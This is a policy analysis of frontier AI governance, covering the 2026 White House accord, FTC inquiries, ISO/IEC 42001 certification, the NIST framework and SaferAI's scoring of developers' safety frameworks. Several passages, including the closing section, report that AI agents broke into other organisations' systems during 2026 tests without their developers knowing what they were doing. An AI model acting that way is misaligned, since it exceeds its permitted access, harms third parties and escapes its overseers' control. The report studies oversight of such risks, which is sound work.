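On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of the text. Each company commits to four "layers of controls and audits":

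- internal controls that monitor models during training and use, and stop them from hacking systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work and that someone fixes any problems;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work; and
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone involved and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

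This division of responsibility closely resembles the one in Measure 8.1 of the EU Code. Every signatory to the accord commits to an external auditor or evaluator, while the Code includes external assurance only "if available". But the four layers do not include a date for the first audit, a duty to publish the findings or any protection for staff who raise concerns.

The companies also left open how the auditor will work. *US AI accord* (Kumari) notes that the accord does not establish a common auditor or a single testing method. The companies will meet to agree on standards themselves. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), an opinion article, claims the accord has a "giant loophole", and its summary includes the question "Who audits the AI auditors?" Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from stricter requirements. The question is still a good one, because Illinois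 has rules on auditors' competence and independence, while the accord only calls for an "independent" auditor.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new legal requirement, though Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops.

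The government's main step since then has been to set up a coordinating body, the Super Intelligence Force. Trump announced this group of senior officials on 4 October, and it is to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about the start of February 2027. Professional firms have also begun to advise directors on the accord. In early November, the accounting firm EY published *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Smith, Link and colleagues, 2026), which recommends more active oversight by boards.

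### How a public promise becomes enforceable

A company can break a voluntary promise without breaking the law, but it takes a greater legal risk if it lies about having kept it. Suppose Northmere announces that an independent auditor checks its safety controls, although it has never hired one. Three bodies of law could apply to that false claim.

| Law | Who can bring a case | What they would mainly have to show |
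|---|---|---|
| FTC Act | Federal Trade Commission | The claim was likely to mislead customers about something that mattered to them |
| Federal securities law | Securities and Exchange Commission or investors | The claim misled investors about something important when they bought or sold shares |
| State frontier AI laws | State attorney general | The company broke its published framework or made a misleading statement about risk |

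**Consumer protection.** The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can sue companies over unfair or deceptive practices. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* notes that the FTC has used this power against companies that failed to take reasonable measures to secure consumers' data. The FTC could argue that Northmere's false claim to have an auditor matters because customers care whether anyone has checked the product. The case would be harder if Northmere had sincerely promised to hire an auditor and later changed its mind, because the promise might not have been deceptive when Northmere made it. For a first deception, the FTC usually obtains an order instead of a fine, and it can seek penalties if the company breaks the order. Its orders in privacy cases have often required years of outside assessments, and a similar order could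 require Northmere to hire an auditor.

**Investor protection.** Securities law applies to private companies that sell shares as well as to listed ones. Northmere's claim about an auditor is specific enough to be proved false. A claim to have "a strong safety culture" would usually carry much less legal risk, because American courts often dismiss vague, optimistic statements as *puffery*, on which no reasonable investor would rely. A promise about culture can therefore be too vague to enforce in an American court, much as it can be under the EU Code.

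**State frontier laws** are the most direct of the three. If Northmere had included the auditor in its published framework, California would have to show only that Northmere had not followed the framework. If Northmere had mentioned the auditor only in a press release, the ban on misleading statements could still apply, because the claim would concern its management of catastrophic risk. The same reasoning covers false claims about keeping the Seoul commitments or the White House accord. A company takes little legal risk if it signs the accord and never mentions it again, but if it publicly describes its new board committee, it has to make sure the description is true.

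### The FTC inquiry and other cases

An FTC spokesperson confirmed on 30 September 2026 that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). The inquiry had begun that summer, and the FTC had not said whether it had found any violation.

Two weeks later, on 14 October, the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena. The agency confirmed this to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*), but most of what is known about the contents comes from an unnamed source quoted by Axios. Each demand reportedly runs to more than 50 pages and covers safety incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials. The FTC also plans to take testimony from senior executives and to send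 demands to other organisations later.

None of these accounts lists governance or culture as a subject. The demands could still produce evidence about both, because internal records of an incident may show who gave a warning and how managers responded. Officials can also use the marketing materials they requested to compare what the companies told customers with what their staff knew. Executives who testify under oath would have to answer in person rather than through the company's lawyers.

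In mid-October, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI for alleged violations of consumer protection law, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. The case concerns the safety and mental health of young users, not how OpenAI governs itself.

The New York and Illinois laws do not take effect until 1 January 2027. From that date, California's attorney general must publish an annual report with anonymised information about the employee reports received under SB 53. The first report should give the public a first indication of how much staff have used the law.

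Federal law could still displace the state rules. SB 53 does not apply "to the extent that it is preempted by federal law", but the White House accord is not a law, so it pre-empts nothing. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that Newsom called for "robust, national regulations" in September. If Congress turned the accord's four layers into a statute and overrode the state laws, every covered developer would need an outside auditor and a board committee, but employees in California could lose SB 53's anonymous channel and protection from retaliation.

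## What does ISO/IEC 42001 certification show about leadership and awareness?

Illinois will require large developers to hire an outside auditor from 2028, but several developers have already paid for audits that no law requires. These audits check a company against ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing work on AI. The standard includes requirements on leadership, roles and staff awareness, so a certificate is one of the few pieces of outside evidence about how a developer runs itself. The value of that evidence depends on exactly what the standard requires and which part of the company the auditor examined.

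### A standard for the organisation, not the product

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) is an Indian edition with identical text.

ISO/IEC 42001 is a *management system standard*, which sets requirements for how an organisation runs itself. An auditor using the standard checks whether a company has a process for assessing risks, such as a model helping users write malware, and whether the company follows that process and corrects it when it fails. A product test might instead measure how often the model gives that help.

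The company writes much of what the auditor checks. It sets its own criteria for separating acceptable risks from unacceptable ones, and its designated managers approve the risks that remain. A developer with a high tolerance for risk could therefore release a dangerous model and keep its certificate, as long as it followed its own process. CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, similarly points out that certification doesn't guarantee that ChatGPT gives accurate answers or that nobody can misuse Claude.

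The standard is also general enough to apply to any organisation that provides or uses AI, so a hospital with a scheduling tool and a frontier developer follow the same clauses.

### "Shall", "should" and notes

In ISO standards, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "can" a possibility. A note gives extra information and cannot impose a requirement. The standard defines a *nonconformity* as the non-fulfilment of a requirement, so an auditor can report one when a company fails to do something it "shall" do, but not when it ignores a note.

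Clause 5.1 lists eight ways in which top managers "shall demonstrate leadership and commitment", including making resources available, telling staff why effective AI management matters, and supporting people who contribute to it. Promoting a good culture is not on the list. The clause mentions culture only in its second note, which states that establishing and modelling a responsible culture "can be an important demonstration of commitment and leadership by top management". Executives could therefore cite their work on culture as evidence of commitment, but an auditor could not fault them for having done none.

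Some summaries of the standard overstate what it requires of leaders. Hicomply (2025), a compliance vendor, writes that leaders "must" promote an ethical AI culture. A customer who relied on that summary would overestimate what a certificate shows.

One likely reason for the omission is that ISO uses a common structure and text for all its management system standards, including those on quality and information security. ISO/IEC 42001 adds material on AI to this template, and its sentence on culture is in a note.

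### The requirements and the evidence

| Provision | What the company must do | Evidence an auditor could accept |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1 Leadership | Top managers show commitment, for example by providing resources and explaining why AI management matters | Interviews with executives, budgets, messages to staff |
| 5.2 Policy | Top managers adopt a written AI policy, with commitments to meet applicable requirements and keep improving | A dated, approved policy and proof that staff received it |
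| 5.3 Roles | Top managers assign responsibilities and tell staff who holds them | Job descriptions, an organisation chart, reports to top managers |
| 7.2 Competence | The company works out which skills the work needs and makes sure people have them | Qualifications, training records |
| 7.3 Awareness | People working under the company's control know the AI policy, how they contribute and what follows if they do not meet the requirements | Interviews with staff, training records |
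| Control A.3.2 | The company defines and allocates AI roles according to its needs | A chart of responsibilities |
| Control A.3.3 | The company sets up a process for reporting concerns about its role with respect to an AI system | A written procedure, a log of reports |

Clause 5.3 of ISO/IEC 42001 specifies only two responsibilities: making sure that the management system meets the standard, and reporting to top managers on how well it performs. One person can hold both, and the clause does not prevent that person from also running research or product development. Measure 8.1 of the EU Code is much stricter, since it describes four responsibilities and expects the executive who monitors risk not to run research or product development.

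The standard requires internal audits, and the company must choose objective and impartial auditors. But the results need only go to "relevant managers", so a developer whose internal auditors report to the chief executive could meet the standard's audit requirements and still fall short of the Code.

The **competence** requirement is among the easier ones to check, because the company must keep documents as evidence that its people are competent. But the company decides what competence the work needs. If it decides that testing a model for dangerous biological knowledge doesn't require a biologist, an auditor would need some expertise of their own to challenge that.

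Clause 7.3, on awareness, requires staff to know about the AI policy. It does not require them to know what dangers a model poses, how to report a concern or which laws protect them if they report one. A tester who can describe the policy accurately can meet the requirement even if she is afraid of her manager.

Certification auditors normally check awareness by talking to staff, which is still valuable because the EU AI Office cannot insist on such conversations when it investigates a model. An auditor who asks ten testers about the AI policy may also hear about other things. But if the testers say they are afraid to object to a launch, the auditor will struggle to find a requirement that the company has breached.

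**Reporting concerns.** The two controls in the table come from Annex A, a list of 38 measures that a company can use to deal with risk. Companies do not have to adopt all of them, but each writes a *statement of applicability* that lists the controls it considers necessary and justifies its inclusions and exclusions. A developer could leave out the control on reporting concerns if it assessed its risks and judged the control unnecessary, although an auditor would probably want a good reason.

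The guidance on this control is better than the control itself. It recommends that companies:

- offer confidentiality, anonymity or both;
- open the process to contractors as well as employees, and promote it to both;
- appoint qualified people with the power to investigate and resolve reports;
- let those people take a report to management promptly;
- protect both the people who report and those who investigate from reprisals; and
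- respond within an appropriate time.

This guidance would protect people who report only inside the company, whom the Code's indicator on retaliation does not cover, and contractors, whom SB 53 does not cover. But every item is only a recommendation, and companies do not have to explain which ones they ignore. A company could probably satisfy an auditor with a written procedure and an email address, even if nobody could report anonymously.

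### How a company obtains a certificate

Private certification bodies, not ISO, inspect companies and issue certificates. They charge a fee and follow general rules in another standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1. The process has six steps.

1. **Scope.** The company decides which of its activities, products and units the management system covers, and records this in a scope statement.
2. **Stage one audit.** The auditor reads the company's documents, checks whether it has begun its own internal audits and management reviews, and judges whether it is ready for the next stage.
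3. **Stage two audit.** The auditor interviews people, observes work and samples records to find out whether the system operates as described.
4. **Decision.** Someone at the certification body who did not carry out the audit decides whether to grant the certificate, which normally lasts three years.
5. **Surveillance.** The auditor returns at least once a year for a shorter visit and checks part of the system.
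6. **Recertification.** Before the three years are up, the auditor reviews the whole system again.

*Accreditation* is a national accreditation body's assessment of whether a certifier is competent and impartial. According to CEPA, the UK's accreditation service approved the British Standards Institution (BSI) in January 2026, making BSI the first certifier under the service's ISO/IEC 42001 scheme.

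In 2025, ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42006, a set of rules for certifiers of AI management systems. AI Era's *ISO/IEC 42001*, a web guide to the management system standard, lists auditors' competence, the calculation of audit time and certification documents among the subjects ISO/IEC 42006 covers. Competence matters because an auditor who has spent a career on information security might not notice that a developer's tests for dangerous capabilities are too easy. Audit time limits how many records an auditor can read and how many people they can meet.

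### What happens when an auditor finds a problem

Suppose an auditor interviews 12 testers at Northmere, the imaginary developer, and one has never heard of the company's AI policy. The auditor would probably record a *minor* nonconformity. If nine had never heard of it, the auditor would probably record a *major* one, because that would cast doubt on whether the management system works at all.

In either case, the standard requires Northmere to correct the problem, look for its cause, check for similar problems elsewhere and record what it did. For a minor nonconformity, the certifier can usually grant the certificate once it has accepted Northmere's plan to fix the problem. For a major one, the certifier must first verify that Northmere has fixed the problem. If the certifier can't do so within six months of the stage two audit, it must repeat that audit before recommending certification.

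A certifier can respond to serious or persistent failures by suspending the certificate, withdrawing it or reducing its scope to exclude the part of the company that failed. These are the only sanctions under the standard, so the certifier cannot fine Northmere, publish a finding against it or delay a launch. The commercial cost could still be substantial. CEPA describes certificates as a way to reassure nervous corporate customers, and some of those customers may require one in their contracts.

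The public learns little from certification. Certifiers will generally confirm whether a certificate is valid and what it covers, but the audit report belongs to the client, so outsiders cannot tell whether a company passed easily or had to correct a dozen problems. The company also chooses and pays its certifier, a weakness shared with the Illinois audits, though accreditation partly offsets it.

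### Which frontier developers hold certificates

Anthropic (2025) announced its certificate on 13 January 2025 and described itself as one of the first frontier developers to obtain one. Schellman Compliance, accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board in the United States, issued the certificate. The announcement refers to "our AI management system" without specifying which products or teams the certificate covers. Anthropic obtained it before ISO/IEC 42006 was published, so Schellman could not have followed the final version of those rules.

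Anthropic had held its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for more than a year when its models broke into other organisations' systems during tests in 2026. The incident shows why a customer should not treat a certificate as proof that a developer's testing is safe. The audit was not necessarily wrong, since a company with a sound process can still make a serious mistake, and the certificate may not have covered the team that ran the tests.

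Microsoft's certificate has a narrower published scope. Enterprise AI World's *Microsoft’s Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot Achieve ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* names two products: a cloud service through which customers use AI models, including OpenAI's, and an assistant for security teams. On that description, an auditor would have examined how Microsoft manages the two products, but would have had no reason to examine how OpenAI trained the models that Microsoft offers, or how Microsoft's own researchers decide whether a new model is too dangerous to develop further.

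A narrow scope also changes who has to show leadership. If a management system covers only part of a company, the standard defines "top management" as the people who direct that part. The head of a cloud division could therefore provide all the evidence for clause 5.1 without the chief executive or the board playing any role in the audit. For a frontier developer, this could leave out the people who make the most important decisions about risk.

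IBM's certificate covers the management system for its Granite open-source language models (Gauthier and Leist, *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001*). IBM obtained it without publishing the framework for severe risks it had promised at Seoul. Amazon's cloud business and Google also hold certificates for parts of their AI operations, according to CEPA.

It is less clear whether OpenAI is certified. CEPA includes it among the certified companies. OpenAI states that it "maintains" an ISO/IEC 42001 management system covering its consumer and business products and models, but it does not call this a certification, although it uses that word for its information security and privacy systems on the same page. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), a table of the audit frameworks that cover each product, has no column for ISO/IEC 42001. Its *Trust Portal*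 names four other ISO standards under which its products are certified. OpenAI may have a certificate that these pages leave out. But a company can follow the standard without hiring an outside auditor, so OpenAI's statement does not establish that one has approved its system.

### What a certificate counts for in law

ISO/IEC 42001 certification does not give a company a presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act, because ISO/IEC 42001 is not a harmonised standard.

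The EU's standards bodies have written a separate standard for the Act, EN 18286, which covers quality management systems. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July 2026 as the first standard to support the Act. BSI's *EN 18286 and EU AI Act webinar* (2026) explains that the standard's structure follows Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to have a quality management system. BSI said that existing standards, including ISO/IEC 42001, do not match those duties as written. BSI sells certification and training, so it benefits when companies need another standard, but CEPA also thinks EN 18286 and ISO/IEC 42001 are not interchangeable.

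EN 18286 became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, after the Commission published a decision on it in the EU's Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. A provider that follows it is now presumed to meet the duties the standard covers, although lawmakers have postponed many of the high-risk rules until December 2027 or later.

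This does little for a frontier developer in its role as a developer of models. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) describes EN 18286 as primarily for organisations that supply high-risk AI systems, such as software for screening job applicants. If Northmere built a recruitment tool on its own model, it could use the standard for the tool, but it would still have to show by other means, such as the Code, that it had assessed and mitigated the model's systemic risks. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18286* notes that the draft of EN 18286 included an annex on how it corresponds to ISO/IEC 42001, so a company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would not have to start again.

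A signatory to the Code could offer its certificate to the AI Office as evidence that it has assigned roles and trained its staff. Officials would learn more from the auditor's reports, which they could request under Article 91. These reports might list nonconformities that the company had not mentioned. The certificate would be weak evidence of compliance with Measure 8.3, on risk culture, because the auditor did not have to examine culture.

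California's SB 53 requires a large developer to describe in its published framework how it incorporates national and international standards. ISO/IEC 42001 certification is voluntary, and the standard itself carries no legal penalty, but a developer that promises in its framework to keep its certificate can be legally penalized for breaking that promise.

### The NIST framework

The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) takes a different approach to culture. It is voluntary guidance for organisations that design, develop or use AI, and it lists outcomes under four functions called Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) adapts the framework for developers of the largest models. It reproduces Govern 4, in which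 teams "are committed to a culture that considers and communicates AI risk".

NIST divides Govern 4 into three more specific outcomes:

- **Govern 4.1:** policies and practices foster a "critical thinking and safety-first mindset", from design to use.
- **Govern 4.2:** teams document the risks and potential impacts of their technology, and communicate about the impacts more broadly.
- **Govern 4.3:** practices enable testing, the identification of incidents and the sharing of information.

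An outsider could check the second and third fairly easily by asking for risk documents, test results and incident logs. A safety-first mindset is as hard to verify as the Code's healthy risk culture. But Govern 4.1 at least places culture among the framework's main outcomes, while ISO/IEC 42001 mentions it in a note to the leadership clause.

NIST also publishes a table that matches its framework to the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001. The table pairs Govern 4.1, its provision on mindset, with provisions on impact assessments, responsible development, responsible use and suppliers, but not with the clauses on leadership or awareness, where a reader might expect to find culture. The mindset is therefore matched mostly to procedures and objectives that a company can write down.

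CEPA points out that the NIST framework has no official certification comparable to ISO/IEC 42001 certification. A developer can announce that it follows Govern 4 without an auditor having interviewed its staff. Laws on misleading claims still apply, but nobody routinely checks such announcements.

A developer could combine the two. ISO/IEC 42001 allows a company to add its own controls to those in Annex A, and the company must implement any control it decides is necessary. Northmere could turn Govern 4.1 into a control that requires a yearly anonymous survey of its testers, results for each team and a written response from the executives. The certification auditor could then report a nonconformity if Northmere skipped the survey or ignored the results. Adding the control would be voluntary, and Northmere could remove it later if it could justify the change in its statement of applicability.

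## What have developers written and done in response?

Developers publish their safety frameworks, so these are easier to examine than their ISO/IEC 42001 audit reports. Most developers use their frameworks to explain how they decide whether to release a model, but far fewer describe anyone who independently checks that decision. The frameworks contain very little about culture.

### Scores for twelve frameworks

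SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk, published *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* in December 2025 and revised it in 2026. Its researchers scored the twelve companies that had kept their Seoul promise to publish a framework. They used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, in four equally weighted groups: risk identification, analysis, treatment and governance.

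A company scored 0% on a criterion if its framework did not mention the subject and 100% if it covered it in exemplary depth. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher first assessed the governance criteria, another assessed the other three groups, and two more checked the scores for consistency.

Overall scores range from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. A framework that combined the best passage on each criterion from all twelve would score 54%. The gap is widest in governance, where the combined framework would score 75% but the median company scored 20%. SaferAI suggests that this is because board risk committees, risk officers and internal auditors have a long history in other industries, while some methods for measuring AI risk may not exist yet. If so, companies have less excuse for low scores on governance than on risk analysis.

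| Developer | Overall | Executive risk officer | Internal audit | Board risk committee | Strong risk culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 75% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 0% | 0% | 90% | 10% |
| G42 | 24% | 25% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Meta | 21% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 25% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| Amazon | 18% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
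| xAI | 16% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 50% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 75% |
| Magic | 11% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| Naver | 10% | 0% | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| Cohere | 8% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 10% |

No company scored above 50% in more than one of the last four columns. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant training and deployment decisions and oversees resources for the company's policy. SaferAI could not tell whether this officer makes risk decisions or checks them. The EU Code treats these as separate responsibilities, so an official would probably ask the same question.

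Microsoft scored highest for internal audit because its framework is subject to the company's existing audit procedures. It is unclear whether the auditors would examine the risks or only check whether staff followed the rules. OpenAI and Naver scored highest for board committees. OpenAI's committee can review management's decisions and require reports. The board can also reverse a decision, a power the Code does not require.

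By comparison, ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% for explaining how they decide whether to go ahead with a model.

These scores measure what companies wrote. A company may have good auditors it never mentions, or it may ignore a promise that earned it a high score. For example, xAI had committed to sharing evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. SaferAI also credited companies for having a process without judging its quality, and it deliberately chose a demanding benchmark.

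SaferAI's assessment calls for some caution. SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework, and G42 came second on governance. Its summary also praises Google DeepMind for involving three named councils in risk decisions, although the same paper notes that DeepMind had replaced their names with "appropriate governance function". DeepMind's score of 10% for an advisory committee reflects the later wording.

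### How little text earns credit for culture

SaferAI divided culture into three equally weighted criteria: a strong tone from the top, a strong risk culture and a strong "speak-up culture". A company could score on the second by committing to build a risk culture or by describing practices that contribute to one, such as risk training, safety drills and continuous updates to the framework.

xAI scored fairly well for risk culture, at 50%, on the basis of one line about surveying employees for their "views and projections of important future developments in AI", such as benchmark results. The Code's indicator is a survey that finds staff comfortable raising concerns. Employees' forecasts about AI would not show whether they feel that way. xAI also lists the survey among information it "may publish", so it is not clear that the company promised to hold one.

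Anthropic's 50% was for compulsory information security training, which may teach staff to protect model weights but doesn't prepare them to challenge a launch.

SaferAI gave its highest score, 75%, to NVIDIA, whose text was more substantial. NVIDIA described "embedding risk-aware practices into the daily work" of engineers, researchers and product managers, interviewing engineering teams about early signs of risk, and holding regular safety drills. An outsider with access to the company could check whether the interviews and drills took place. But NVIDIA scored only 10% on speaking up, and four of the Code's seven indicators concern how staff raise concerns and how the company treats them afterwards. A good score from SaferAI is therefore weak evidence that a company meets Measure 8.3.

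Companies could earn credit for their leaders' tone with even less effort. xAI scored 50% for general statements, including one that it "seriously considers safety and security". None of the culture criteria covers managers' bonuses or who sets testers' pay, although these are among the easiest parts of culture to document.

xAI scored 58% across the three criteria, second only to Anthropic, although it described no risk officer, advisory committee or board committee that oversees risk. This score hardly affected its overall result, because culture makes up 10% of the governance score and governance a quarter of the total. Full marks on all three criteria are worth 2.5 points out of 100, and the criterion on risk culture alone is worth less than one point.

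### A more generous count

Five months earlier, Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) had asked the easier question of whether companies' public documents contained passages relevant to each safety and security measure in the third draft of the Code. For *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, they searched documents from more than a dozen companies, including frameworks and model cards, and found relevant passages from at least five companies for most of the measures.

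This suggests that much of the draft was already familiar to developers. It does not show that any company complied, and the researchers said they did not mean it to indicate legal compliance. The two results do not conflict, because a vague sentence can count as a relevant passage and still score 10% under SaferAI's criteria. Lily Stelling and Siméon Campos worked on both, so the results are not fully independent.

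The finding also covers most of the measures rather than all of them, so it does not show that five companies had written about risk culture. Eight of the twelve frameworks later scored 10% or less on that subject.

### What five large developers have published

The table entries for Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta describe the versions that SaferAI scored. Anthropic has since replaced its version. The entry for OpenAI also includes a newer document. Of the five, only Meta refused to sign the Code.

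| Developer | Who holds risk roles | Text on culture | Text on staff who speak up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (May 2025 version) | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, receive reports. | Compulsory security training | Anonymous reporting, planned protection from retaliation, and a route to the board if a report concerns the officer |
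| OpenAI | Leadership decides and a Safety Advisory Group advises. A board committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. OpenAI Ireland's board oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. | Almost none | A whistleblower policy, but no promise against retaliation |
| Google DeepMind | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" | Little | None that earned credit |
| Microsoft | Designated senior executives own risks. There is a Chief Responsible AI Officer and an internal audit. | Almost none | Existing reporting channels, with anonymity and protection from retaliation |
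| Meta | A leadership team, with little detail about its members' roles | None that earned credit | None that earned credit |

Signing the Code does not seem to have made much difference to these public texts. Google and Amazon signed and Meta refused, but all three scored 0% on speaking up. Amazon also scored 0% on risk culture. This is partly because several companies wrote their frameworks before the Code existed. But Google DeepMind named fewer governance bodies than before when it revised its framework in September 2025, two months after the Code appeared.

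Anthropic's text was the most useful for an employee with a concern. It said who would receive a report and provided an alternative if the concern was about that person. Anthropic also promised not to impose non-disparagement terms, which forbid people to criticise the company, in ways that could discourage current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public. An employee would still need a full whistleblower policy that explains who investigates reports, how soon they respond, and what she can do if they dismiss her concern.

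OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to serve as both its published framework under California's SB 53 and the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. The company still describes its older Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

In its section on responsibility, OpenAI names companies and a board rather than executives. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for compliance with California's law, and OpenAI Ireland Limited for compliance with the Code. The Irish company's directors oversee systemic risk for EU purposes, but OpenAI does not state whether they can delay a launch. The committee that can review leadership's decisions belongs to the OpenAI Foundation's board. An official applying Measure 8.1 would want to know what the Irish directors learn about a new model and whether they learn it in time to object.

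The document lists several senior posts, including the heads of Preparedness and Safety Systems and the chief compliance officer, as people who may propose changes to the framework, but not as holders of the Code's four responsibilities. For assurance, OpenAI relies on legal and compliance reviews of whether its risk management follows the framework. Lawyers can judge whether staff followed a procedure but may not notice that a test was too easy.

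OpenAI includes no passage on risk culture or whistleblowing in this document. Its closest statements are that its security programme promotes awareness across the organisation and that it may learn of an incident through "employee escalation", among other ways. The document is a summary, so the version for the AI Office may contain more. OpenAI is unlikely to have omitted these topics because it was unfamiliar with the Code, since it writes in *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* that it contributed to the Code and endorsed it.

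It is also debatable whether a framework has to discuss culture. The Code's glossary suggests that it does, but METR reads Measure 1.1 more narrowly, as requiring a description of how the company will comply with Commitments 2 to 6. On that reading, OpenAI could leave culture out of its framework but would still have to promote it in practice.

### What a full answer to Measure 8.3 could look like

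METR's example framework gives "promotion of a healthy risk culture" its own heading, between the allocation of resources and readiness for serious incidents. The heading appeared in the August 2025 draft and stayed in the November draft, which METR expanded to cover SB 53. METR put the text in the public domain, so any developer may copy it. METR also warned that the example is not state of the art, might not fully comply with the rules, and does not represent what METR would recommend if the law did not require it.

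A company that copied only the heading would promise nothing. The table shows what Northmere, the imaginary developer, could write under it. The right-hand column gives the closest passage SaferAI quoted from a real framework. "Not scored" means SaferAI had no specific criterion for the subject.

| The Code's indicator | What Northmere could promise | Closest real passage |
|---|---|---|
| Tone from the top | After each launch decision, the chief executive will tell all staff how the framework affected it. | xAI's statement that it takes safety and security seriously |
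| Challenge | Testers will have three working days to study results before a launch meeting. The minutes will record each objection and the answer. | OpenAI's advisory group, which makes recommendations to leadership |
| Incentives and independence | Testers' pay will not depend on launch dates, and no product manager will set it. | Not scored |
| Anonymous surveys | An outside firm will ask staff every six months whether they feel able to object. Executives will reply to the results in writing. | xAI's survey about future developments in AI |
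| Reporting channels | Northmere will acknowledge a report within seven days. The board's risk committee will see all open reports each quarter. | Anthropic's anonymous reporting process, with its route to the board |
| Yearly notice of the policy | Every January, all staff and contractors will receive the whistleblower policy, which Northmere will also publish. | Not scored |
| No retaliation | Northmere will protect people who report inside or outside the company. The risk committee will review any dismissal of a person who reported within the past year. | Microsoft's protection for people who use its reporting channels |

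The table would fit on about a page. Northmere would go further than the Code in some places, for example by protecting people who report only inside the company. Several of its promises have a partial precedent, which makes it harder for another developer to call them impractical.

OpenAI's structure is good but has a loophole. Its Safety Advisory Group can recommend that leadership delay a model, but OpenAI reserves the right to decide without the group's participation. Northmere could avoid a similar loophole by promising not to hold a launch meeting until the testers have had their three days.

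Northmere's lawyers might still advise against publishing the page. SaferAI acknowledges that detailed commitments may expose a company to liability, and California could penalise Northmere for breaking one. The company could instead put the same rules in an internal policy, which the AI Office could request but customers and job applicants could not read.

### Anthropic's rewrite of its scaling policy

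In version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral promise to pause. This weakened the policy but doesn't necessarily mean that Anthropic's governance failed. Under the previous version, the board had the power to approve the policy, and the company had to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust about changes. If Anthropic followed those rules, the people responsible for the policy considered the promise and agreed to drop it. A governance provision can determine who makes a decision and what information they receive, but it can't make them choose the more cautious option.

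SaferAI cites the rewrite as an example of openness because Anthropic explained its reasons at length. SaferAI contrasts this with xAI, which replaced "would" with "may" throughout its promises in August 2025 and dropped a commitment to have outside testers attack its safeguards. It found no clear justification for those changes.

Anthropic has not always been so open. According to SaferAI, it lowered one security standard's requirements for protection against insiders a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, which had to meet that standard. SaferAI found no justification for this change either. The timing suggests pressure from the launch schedule but does not prove it, since the original standard may have been unrealistic. Records of the decision would be more informative, especially if they showed who proposed the change and whether the security team objected.

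The same applies to the February rewrite of Anthropic's policy. The company published its reasons, but an outsider assessing its risk culture would also want to know who argued against the change, what answer they received, and whether they still have the same influence.

### Two readings of the summer's incidents

OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies whose agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests in 2026, had the highest overall scores in SaferAI's study. This weakens the case for treating a good framework as evidence of a safe company. But the comparison is not entirely fair, because both companies build some of the most capable models, and a less careful rival might not have noticed or disclosed a similar incident.

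One reading is that the companies' formal governance did not work. Both companies had written procedures for important decisions, and Anthropic also had a dedicated officer and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Yet the failures happened during testing, which these arrangements are supposed to control. The Commission has said that companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing, in which case the officers and committees could not have known either.

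A milder reading is that the governance was incomplete. OpenAI scored 0% for internal audit and Anthropic 25%, so there may have been nobody independent to question whether the tests were safe. The rules may also have had the wrong scope, since a company can have a careful procedure for releasing a model and a much looser one for testing it. OpenAI, for example, applies the assessments in its newer framework to externally deployed models, and to internal use only in some cases.

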